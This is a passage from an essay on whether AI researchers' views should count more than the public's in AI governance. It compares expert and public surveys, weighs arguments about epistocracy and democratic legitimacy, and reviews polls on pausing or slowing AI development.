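# Should AI researchers' views count more than the public's in AI governance?

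## Where AI researchers and the public agree and differ

Since 2018, social scientists have put similar questions about AI to the general public and to AI researchers, meaning people who publish technical work on AI. The two groups share many worries but differ widely over how much good AI will do. Where they disagree, governments and companies have to decide whose view should count for more in AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, company rules and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI.

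That question runs together two kinds of weight. Take a car owner whose mechanic says the brakes have about a month left in them. The owner knows nothing about brakes and ought to believe the mechanic over her own guess. This is weight as evidence: how far someone's view should change what others believe to be true. Whether to pay for new brakes, sell the car or take the bus remains her choice, since it is her money. This is weight in the decision: how much formal power someone has over the outcome. The mechanic can deserve almost complete belief about the brakes and still have no vote on the car. The mechanic also earns money from repairs, which is a reason to discount the advice a little, and the owner has evidence of her own, because she knows how she drives. (Other people on the road have a stake too, which is why many governments require inspections.)

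Someone who rates an AI risk as "very important" in a survey may be making a forecast, stating a value or expressing distrust of whoever would manage the risk. Survey questions about AI seldom distinguish between these.

### The founding comparison, 2018–2019

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford, produced the first comparison of the two groups' views several years before ChatGPT, so its results are dated. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a June 2018 survey of 2,000 US adults, weighted to match the adult population. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire.

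Each researcher saw a random five of 13 issues and rated how important it was for tech companies and governments to manage each one carefully over the next ten years. The scale ran from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important), with 2 meaning "somewhat important", and the public had rated the same issues on the same scale. Researchers rated nearly every issue about 2.5. The exception was the risk from US–China competition over AI, which researchers rated 1.77 and the public rated 2.52, a gap of a quarter of the scale.

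Zhang and colleagues suggest that a researcher may think the geopolitical danger is real and still doubt that "careful management" by companies and governments would help. In that case, the two groups disagree about a fact, whether management works, and the gap is poor evidence that researchers care less about geopolitics. Researchers' answers also varied by where they had studied. Those with first degrees from Chinese universities averaged 2.26 and those with first degrees from European universities averaged 1.59, so a different mix of respondents would have produced a different average for researchers.

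The gap in trust is harder to explain away. The researchers imagined that an organisation could strongly shape advanced AI, and rated how far they trusted it to act in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) through 1 (not too much) and 2 (a fair amount) to 3 (a great deal). Those working in the United States gave the US military 0.73. The US public gave it 1.56, which is about midway between "not too much" and "a fair amount" but still one of the highest scores the public gave any organisation on the list. The public's survey asked about "confidence" rather than trust, but that difference in wording is probably too small to explain a gap of 0.83. It is also unclear what technical expertise contributes here, since someone can know how a neural network learns without knowing how a defence department behaves. The researchers' score therefore deserves much less weight than their opinion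 on, say, how often an image classifier fails.

AI researchers and the public mostly agreed on which issues mattered most. Both placed data privacy, mass surveillance and the safety of autonomous vehicles among their top five. Researchers rated failures of critical AI systems and bias in criminal justice slightly higher than the public did. The public was more concerned about unemployment, bias in hiring and "value alignment", which Zhang and colleagues define as AI systems being safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values.

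AI researchers had the most trust in scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies such as CERN. The public partly shared this trust in scientists. Zhang and Dafoe found that 50% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public's interest, compared with 49% for the military.

The public was also divided. Overall, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. Support was 58% among people with computer science or programming experience and 31% among those without. It was 59% in households earning over $100,000 and 33% in those earning under $30,000. Familiarity with the technology may increase support, and so may job security. Zhang and Dafoe note that the less enthusiastic groups tend to hold jobs at higher risk of automation. In their regression, programming experience and income each predict support when other characteristics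 are held constant, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

### Optimism and regulation

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran a larger comparison in 2024, published as *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed 5,410 US adults in August and 1,013 US-based "AI experts" between August and October. Pew drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 conferences, whose subjects included business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so they are a wider group than AI researchers.

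Among experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The gap was wider when people were asked about their own prospects. 76% of experts thought AI would benefit them, compared with 24% of the public, and a third of the public was unsure. Experts may be more optimistic because they better understand what AI can do, but they may also be correctly predicting that AI will benefit people in their field. Both groups could be right about their own lives, in which case better information would not close the gap.

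The experts were more optimistic than the public on some questions but not all. Across the economy, 64% of the public and 39% of experts expected fewer jobs, but for truck drivers, 62% of experts and 33% of the public expected losses. Technical experts probably deserve more trust on a narrow question like truck driving, which depends on what a particular machine can do. Only about one in ten people in either group expected AI to do any good in elections.

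The two groups held similar views on regulation. Some 56% of experts and about six in ten adults worried more that the US government would do too little than that it would go too far. Similar shares (57% and 55%) wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Majorities of both groups also lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. These results show agreement only on a general direction, because none of the questions had respondents choose between specific policies, such as licensing AI developers or making them liable for harm.

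Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive effect on the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women in the general public. A panel split evenly between men and women would have put the overall expert figure at about 50% instead of 56%. General optimism differed less by employer. In the same study, Pew Research Center put it at 63% among experts in private companies and 55% among those in universities. Trust in the industry differed more, with 60% of university experts having little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts who worked for companies. Being paid by a company may affect experts' judgement, or people who trust companies may be more likely to work for them, but the survey data aren't enough to determine which.

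### Shared worries and the deficit model

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London (UCL) survey of a group closer to AI researchers in the strict sense. The team invited 99,516 AI preprint authors in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They reused questions from 2023 surveys of the British public to compare the two groups' answers.

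Researchers and the British public picked the same three leading harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next choice was worse customer service, while researchers chose a loss of social interaction. Some 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers, but 36% of the public, said they did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives.

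Researchers and the British public hold similar views on training data once undecided respondents are excluded. Between 43% (industry) and 47% (universities) of researchers said AI companies should need the creator's explicit permission to train on text or images, while 37% of the public chose that answer. But a quarter of the public answered "don't know", against 5% of researchers. Excluding those answers raises the public's figure to about 49%.

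Experts and the public fear much the same things, but they may reach different verdicts on AI as a whole because they weigh benefits and risks differently. Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University had 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the German public rate scenarios for the coming decade, drawn from a list of 71. Petrova (2026) reports in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that perceived benefits influenced the experts' overall judgement about three times as strongly as risks did. Risks weighed much more heavily in the public's judgement. The two groups could therefore still disagree about AI even if they agreed completely on the probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a compatible result from Luye Bao and colleagues' survey of 2,352 AI scientists, 40.9% of whom saw both high risks and high benefits, compared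 with 21.2% of the public.

Many researchers think the public disagrees with them because it does not understand AI, a view that scholars of science call the deficit model. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that UCL's researchers tended to hold this view and wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream". Downstream involvement concerns how people use AI, such as what a hospital does with a diagnostic tool, while upstream involvement concerns what gets researched, such as whether public money should go into building that tool or something else.

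When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers in a free-text question what one thing most worried them about AI, 5.4% of the 3,718 answers (about 200) concerned the public's misunderstanding of it. Only 0.1%, a handful, concerned the lack of public involvement in governing AI, although most of the same researchers thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. Because the question asked for a single greatest worry, someone who favoured more participation could easily have written about something else.

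The deficit model treats every disagreement as a gap in knowledge before anyone has checked whether it is one. People do hold false beliefs about AI, and correcting them is useful, but O'Donovan and colleagues regard the model as a flawed account of public mistrust. The Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gave an early example of this reasoning in a web chapter on its 2018 survey. It observed that Americans rated harm from AI as a fairly low global risk, contrasted this with some expert assessments, and suggested "efforts to educate the public". In a footnote, it noted that experts polled by the World Economic Forum had also ranked harm from new technologies, including AI, as less likely and less serious than other global risks, so it was far from clear who needed educating or about what.

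In two polls, Americans seemed willing to give experts a large role in policy but unwilling to leave values out. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October poll in which Americans put the most trust in independent experts, from outside both government and the AI industry, to regulate AI. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), Americans thought that 57% of the focus in policy debates should be on science and 42% on the public's values. The public is still uneasy about AI, however. In five national polls collected in Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026), between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

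### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

AI experts think a major disaster caused by AI is more likely than the public does. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups how likely AI was to cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert answered 62% and the public 35%. This counts against the view that ignorance makes the public anxious about AI, because on this question the public would become more worried if it adopted the experts' view.

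This result doesn't contradict Pew's, since a person can expect AI to do a great deal of good and also expect a disaster or two. Bao's figures suggest that many scientists expect both. Whether the experts' forecast is accurate is a separate question, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had recently underestimated the pace of progress, and that the public had underestimated it even more.

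Agreement on forecasts does not guarantee agreement on policy either. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the median economist and the median member of the public both expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. But the economists favoured retraining for workers (71.8%) far more than a universal basic income (37.4%) or a government job guarantee (13.7%), while the public supported both retraining and the broader measures. The sample included 69 economists and 401 members of the public, surveyed from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026 (beSpacific, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). These economists are not AI researchers, and they may reject a job guarantee because of another factual belief, that it would work badly.

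*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), a small study with 2025 fieldwork, found the most pessimistic experts. It surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. In the survey, 46% of practitioners and 83% of the public saw AI's present effect on society as negative, and 51% of practitioners expected its future effect to be negative. Training AI on copyrighted material without consent had the support of 31% of practitioners and 4% of the public, a much clearer split than in the UCL data. The study recruited through university email lists, social media and industry contacts, and 30% of its "public" worked in technology, so its percentages are a poor guide to the size of any gap, though the direction of the gap matches other surveys.

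Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) includes charts of expert and public opinion with the same figures as Pew's 2024 survey, such as the 64% of adults who expect AI to eliminate jobs. These charts therefore add no evidence beyond that survey.

### What the samples can support

The studies define "expert" differently and reached very different slices of each population.

| Comparison | Who counted as an expert | Experts who answered | Public sample |
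|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 524 (17% response), 2019 | 2,000 US adults, 2018 |
| McClain and colleagues | Authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, including policy, business and ethics | 1,013 in the US, unweighted, 2024 | 5,410 US adults, 2024 |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI preprints | 4,260 worldwide (7.6% response), 2024 | Separate UK surveys, 2023 |
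| Loakman and Lin | Self-described AI academics and industry staff | 76 volunteers, 2025 | 212 volunteers, 2025 |

A low response rate biases a survey only when the people who reply hold different opinions from those who don't, and there is some reason to suspect such a difference. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not answer an invitation to another large survey of AI authors. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she guessed that such surveys attract junior people and people "keen to have their voices heard", and pointed out that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

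Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting the answers. If too few young people reply, for example, each young respondent counts for a bit more. That requires knowing the true make-up of the population, and nobody has a census of AI experts. Pew therefore left its expert answers unweighted and warns that they represent only the experts who responded. A legislator would be wrong to cite the 56% as what "AI researchers think", because many of those experts may not be technical researchers and the figure does not cover experts who didn't respond.

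Differences in country and survey date affect some findings more than others. O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers from around the world with the British public, but they checked the UK-based researchers separately and found no substantial divergence on the major issues. In the GovAI comparison, the public rated OpenAI before it announced its change from a non-profit to a "capped-profit" company and the researchers rated it afterwards, so the two ratings are not directly comparable.

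The gap in optimism is probably real despite these limitations, since it appears in American, British and German data, under several definitions of "expert", and is 30 points or more in both the Pew and UCL studies. The gap over US–China competition is much less certain because it comes from one question in one pair of surveys. The remaining weakness is the age of the data. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reported in August that about half of Americans were still more concerned than excited about AI, close to the 51% of 2024. But the experts' 56% dates from autumn 2024, and AI systems have changed a great deal since then.

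## Does knowing more about AI entitle researchers to more say?

The case for giving AI researchers more say is a version of a much older case for epistocracy, which is rule in which people with more knowledge have more political power. The philosopher David Estlund divided the older argument into three claims in *Democratic Authority* (2008), and the division works for AI too:

- Truth: some AI policies are better than others, whatever people vote for.
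- Knowledge: AI researchers know better than the public which policies those are.
- Authority: people who know better should have more say.

The conclusion needs all three. The car owner with worn brakes agrees that her mechanic knows better, and she still keeps the decision.

### Facts, values and machines that might feel

The truth claim is hard to reject outright. If a law requires companies to run a safety test that cannot detect the danger in question, the law fails by its supporters' own standards, however large its majority in parliament.

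But most policy questions mix facts with values. Whether a six-month delay before releasing a model would reduce cyberattacks is a question of fact, though a hard one. How many prevented attacks would justify a six-month wait for a useful medical tool is a question of value, and someone could know every relevant fact without having an answer. (Some philosophers think questions of value have correct answers too. Even then, publishing papers on neural networks isn't an obvious way to find them.)

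One survey comes close to separating forecasts about AI from views on what to do about it. In May 2024, a team led from GovAI asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about AI systems with "subjective experience", meaning systems that perceive and feel things from their own point of view (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*). The two groups' forecasts of when such systems will exist did not differ significantly, but their views on what to do about them did.

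| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance that such systems exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Median chance that they exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Agree that developers should never build them | 17% | 41% |
| Agree that governments should regulate them now | 41% | 66% |
| Agree that developers should adopt safeguards now | 68% | 85% |

The forecasts count against a simple deficit model, in which the public is cautious because films have misled people into expecting conscious machines soon. The public's median estimate of the chance that AI will never have experiences was even higher than researchers' (25%, against 10%).

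The rest of the gap isn't necessarily about values, because the groups also disagreed about other facts. More of the public (59%) than researchers (46%) thought that AI systems with experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without them, and someone who expects more danger has a reason to want a ban. Most of the public, but not most researchers, also thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge. Correcting this belief, if it is wrong, might even increase support for a ban, because people would no longer think a ban ruled out AI therapists and judges. Dreksler and colleagues say they cannot tell whether concern for people, concern for the AI systems or general caution drives the public's preferences. An experiment that gave people the facts and then measured whether their policy views changed would better show how much of the gap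 comes from factual disagreement.

Nobody has a reliable test for experience in a machine, so similar forecasts don't show that the two groups are equally knowledgeable either. Both groups rated technical AI researchers among the most important sources of expertise on whether a system has experience, alongside neuroscientists, psychologists and AI ethics researchers. The public was therefore willing to give weight to researchers' views as evidence while disagreeing with them about what developers should build.

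### Does technical skill extend to forecasting?

Policy is mostly about the future, so the knowledge claim requires researchers to predict what AI will do and how a rule would change it. The largest collection of their predictions comes from the autumn of 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. They asked when an AI system, given a list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics such as the Millennium Prize problems, could solve one "without more input from humans". The combined forecast gave an even chance within 27 years, or by about 2050, which was later than for any of the other 38 tasks in the survey.

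It took three years. In September 2026, 10,000 autonomous AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had set its model to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

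In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls the hypothesis the most famous problem in mathematics. The proof fits the survey's wording less well because Alpöge guided the search, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes. Even the Navier–Stokes case isn't entirely clear-cut, because Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had used OpenAI's software on closely related problems, and OpenAI could not rule out that de-identified data from their sessions had helped improve its models.

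A forecast that gives an even chance within 27 years also allows some chance within three, so one early proof doesn't make it unreasonable. The survey's internal inconsistencies are arguably a bigger problem. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When asked a nearly identical question, when machines could do every occupation, they put the even chance at 2116. On the question about tasks, respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put the even chance 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for set years put it 34 years away. A government shouldn't build a timetable on estimates that can double with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers have no special training in forecasting, but still consider them among the people best placed to make an informed guess.

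Scored forecasts are a fairer test. In 2022, 169 specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) predicted developments in AI, climate technology, weapons and other fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters and specialists forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked around the third percentile of the tournament.

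Specialist knowledge did seem to help with forecasting AI. On four measures of AI progress, specialists gave an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, and superforecasters gave 9.7%, both low. Across all the subjects, individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that continued the current trend. The claim that researchers know more therefore holds in a modest form. Their predictions about what AI will soon be able to do deserve more trust than the public's, but perhaps no more than the formula's.

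The advantage can also disappear. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Its *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median as 20% by 2030 and reports that all three groups answered similarly. Some forecasters had good reason to give low numbers, because the question required the Clay Institute to accept the solution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication. This delay made a "yes" by 2027 nearly impossible whatever AI achieved, but it mattered much less for 2030.

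All of these questions concern what AI can do. The effect of a licensing law on competition, or of a job guarantee on wages, depends on economics, law and politics. There is little reason to expect machine-learning researchers to know more about these subjects than other educated people.

### What to do when experts disagree

Researchers can't pass on knowledge as a group if they don't agree. Grace and colleagues asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity. About 35% chose slower than the current speed, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster. A government that left the question to researchers would find the same political disagreement among them.

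About 55% of the researchers asked thought that people's worries about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. But many people who understand the research are worried too. Between 38% and 51% of researchers in the same survey, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a layperson should choose between rival experts. He proposed looking at five things: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, what qualified judges think of each expert's competence, each expert's interests and biases, and how often each has been right before.

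Several ways of judging which experts to trust give little help in AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could cause human extinction, but LeCun dismisses the idea, so credentials don't show which of them to believe. Counting the experts on each side helps only to the extent that they formed their views independently, as the philosopher Alvin Goldman stressed, and AI researchers read the same papers and attend the same conferences.

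Goldman had the most hope for track records, because a layperson can sometimes check them without understanding the theory. Anyone can see whether an eclipse arrives when the astronomer said it would. Checking track records works reasonably well for short-term questions about AI, but hardly at all for catastrophic risks. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of the long-run risks to humanity, so neither optimists nor pessimists can use the scores to support their view.

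A layperson may do better to use the median forecast than to choose whom to believe. In the tournament, the median was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. But on the Millennium Prize question, a quarter of experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less. A legislator who hears only the median, 20%, will miss how unsure the experts are, and may choose a policy that works only if the median is right.

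### Money and independence

A second objection to the knowledge claim is that researchers may know more and still give bad advice, because the industry pays many of them. Industry capture, in which research or regulation comes to favour the companies concerned, needn't involve dishonesty. A researcher who owns shares in her employer loses money if a rule she recommends slows the company down, and a professor whose experiments need a company's computers has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

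Companies produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford figures cited in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026). Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of people finishing AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. These figures show how many researchers have a possible conflict of interest, but not how much it changes what they say.

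Working in industry seems to make little difference to researchers' forecasts. Grace and colleagues found that industry and university researchers gave the same median estimate of the risk of human extinction, 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) likewise reports no systematic differences between the computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy professionals on the institute's regular panel of AI experts. Pew did, however, find university experts much more suspicious of AI companies than company experts were. But comparing universities with companies can't detect a bias that both share, and academics who depend on industry grants and computers may well share one.

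However, a conflict of interest doesn't make a claim false. It is a reason to rely less on someone's word, so it matters most when there is no other evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both had much to gain from announcing famous proofs, but they published them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. That made the companies' motives almost irrelevant to whether the proofs were correct. There is no such check on a company's assurance that its next model will be safe. Critics of the industry can have conflicts of interest too. Daly argues for decentralised control of technology and runs a project that develops it, but this has no bearing on whether the 90% figure is right.

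Throwing out interested testimony can also be a mistake. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize problem, within perhaps a year and a half. The problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the experts with high forecasts often treated this as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts tended to ignore it or dismiss it as corporate talk. One cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. The proof came 20 months after Hassabis spoke, from a rival company. Here, a layperson who favoured the disinterested expert would have backed the wrong one. (It is only one case. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the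 road in 2020.)

Some researchers give warnings that go against their own financial interest. These warnings deserve extra weight because financial gain, the most obvious selfish motive, doesn't explain them. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back, but he didn't know that when he refused. His refusal is good evidence that he believed what he said about the company, and weaker evidence that he was right.

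A chief executive's warning is harder to interpret. Saying that a product could be dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and a licensing scheme might burden small competitors more than the company that proposes it. People who worry about AI risk also receive funding. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, paid for the survey by Grace and colleagues.

### From knowing better to deciding

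Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) gives the best-known modern defence of letting knowledge affect political power, which could support giving researchers more say if they did know which AI policies were best. Brennan argues that defendants have a strong complaint against being punished on the verdict of jurors who ignored the evidence or didn't understand it. Voters also impose decisions on other people by force, often with higher stakes, so he thinks citizens have a similar right not to be subject to incompetent decisions. He discusses several remedies, such as extra votes for people who pass a test of basic political knowledge, or a council of knowledgeable citizens that could veto laws but not make them. For AI, the council might be a body of researchers who could block a badly designed safety law.

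Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He would ask a would-be expert ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks political power must be justified in terms that all reasonable people could accept, because it is power over people who haven't agreed to it. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. A machine-learning professor, a trade unionist and a priest would each name different people as competent to decide whether AI should replace care workers.

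Brennan answers this by arguing that incompetent people have no right to exercise power over others. This improves on the argument that knowledgeable people have earned power, but somebody still has to write the competence test, and people who disagree about who is competent will also disagree about what it should ask. Brennan's argument also supports AI researchers less than it may seem to, because he has in mind knowledge of politics and social science, and someone can be brilliant at training neural networks without knowing how a bill becomes law.

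Estlund also worries about hidden bias. Any educated group will differ from the population in class, race, sex and other ways, and some of those differences may distort its judgement enough to cancel the benefit of its knowledge. Brennan replies that statisticians can correct for this by surveying people's views, knowledge and demographic characteristics, then estimating what the whole public would want if it were well informed. That would deal with a known imbalance, such as the shortage of women among Pew's experts. But Estlund's concern includes biases that nobody has identified, and statisticians can't adjust for a characteristic they haven't thought to measure.

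AI researchers differ from the public in having chosen to spend their careers on AI, and this difference is very hard to correct for. People who think the technology should not exist seldom take a doctorate in it, so a sample of researchers will contain few of them. Giving those few extra weight would make the result depend on a handful of unusual people.

Experts can still hold power in a democracy. Central banks set interest rates, and drug regulators keep medicines off the market. Their authority comes from elected legislatures, which delegated it to them for their expertise and can take it back. Researchers could have considerable weight in decisions about AI on the same terms.

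### Can a mixed group judge better?

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues against epistocracy in *Democratic Reason* (2013) on the grounds that a large and varied group can make better decisions than a small group of its ablest members. If she is right, even someone who cares only about good results has a reason to include the public.

Landemore's argument draws on a mathematical result that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In their model, people search for the best solution to a problem, and each person improves a solution step by step until they get stuck. The best individuals get stuck at good solutions, but because they think alike, they tend to get stuck at the same ones. In a varied group, someone can usually improve the solution where another person got stuck. Hong and Page proved that, under certain conditions, a random group drawn from a large pool of problem-solvers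 will almost certainly outperform a group of the best individuals. Landemore adds that nobody knows in advance which perspectives a future political problem will need, so the safest course is to include everyone.

The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on its conditions. Everyone must be reasonably competent, and for every solution short of the best, someone in the pool must be able to improve on it. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that assumptions like these come close to guaranteeing the conclusion, and that the theorem therefore has little bearing on real groups. The forecasting data give her argument some support, since the educated public scored so far below the specialists that adding such forecasts to a specialist panel might well make the panel's forecasts worse. But the specialists' shared surprise at AI's progress in mathematics is the sort of common blind spot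 that Landemore has in mind. It isn't clear that the public would have corrected it, since the public's Millennium Prize forecasts were much the same as the specialists'.

The theorem also assumes that everyone in the group uses the same V, so they agree on which outcomes are better and differ only in how they look for them. That may be roughly true of a group trying to reduce fraud by chatbots, but it is not true of people deciding whether anyone should build a machine that can suffer, where 41% of the public and 17% of researchers say never. A varied group might find more of the relevant considerations in such a case, but the theorem gives no reason to expect its members to agree on an answer.

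## Do polls give governments a mandate to slow AI?

A democratic mandate is the public's authorisation for a particular course of action. A party that wins an election after promising to build a railway more or less has a mandate to build it. Campaigners for slower AI development claim a similar mandate based on opinion polls.

One of the better recent polls is from the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which interviewed 2,140 US adults in late September 2026. It used a panel recruited by random sampling, whereas many online polls rely on people who signed up to take surveys. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

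Other results from 2026 vary around that figure. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for February, with 16% choosing "not sure". An Economist/YouGov poll in May found 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). But only half of the voters in another September poll agreed, according to Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026). Differences in wording and sampling probably explain much of the spread.

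People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to slow it down, just as many think rents are rising too fast but oppose rent control. Polls that name a policy are more useful here, though several come from organisations with a stake in the answer. Verasight, a survey company, published *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025). The Future of Life Institute (2025), a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a poll by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a later poll in which the firm asked voters about superintelligence, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, covered a poll on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. *Voters say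 go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that offered voters a choice between caution and speed.

| Source | Sample | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,509 US adults, July–August 2025 | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% for, 16% against, 17% not sure |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe | Just under two-thirds for |
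| Balara | Registered US voters, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Mousicos | 1,000 registered US voters, September 2026 | Companies building superintelligence | 58% against |
| Common Dreams | US voters, September 2026 | A pause until guardrails exist, plus a complete ban on superintelligence | More than two-thirds for |

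A September 2026 poll suggests a limit to this support. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about its scientific benefits. A pause is a temporary stop, so some people who favour one when a pollster describes it may want something milder.

### Opinion outside the United States

The best evidence from other countries comes from an experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US pairs of invented regulatory proposals, and respondents had to pick one from each pair. The proposals varied independently in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.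 This let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

Respondents chose proposals that prioritised safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals that prioritised innovation, a gap roughly four times as large as those for the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, and was not statistically significant in China. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones. A treaty to slow AI would most need the US and China, the two countries whose publics showed no preference for international rules.

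In the UK, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024. Their report, *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), found that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it, up from 62% two years earlier. It also found that 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that policy should take account of the expectations and experiences of the people who live with these systems, and half of respondents didn't feel that decisions about AI represented their views. That is a good argument for consulting the public but not for slowing AI in particular, because a regulator could have the power to withdraw a dangerous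 product without affecting the pace of research.

### From a majority to a mandate

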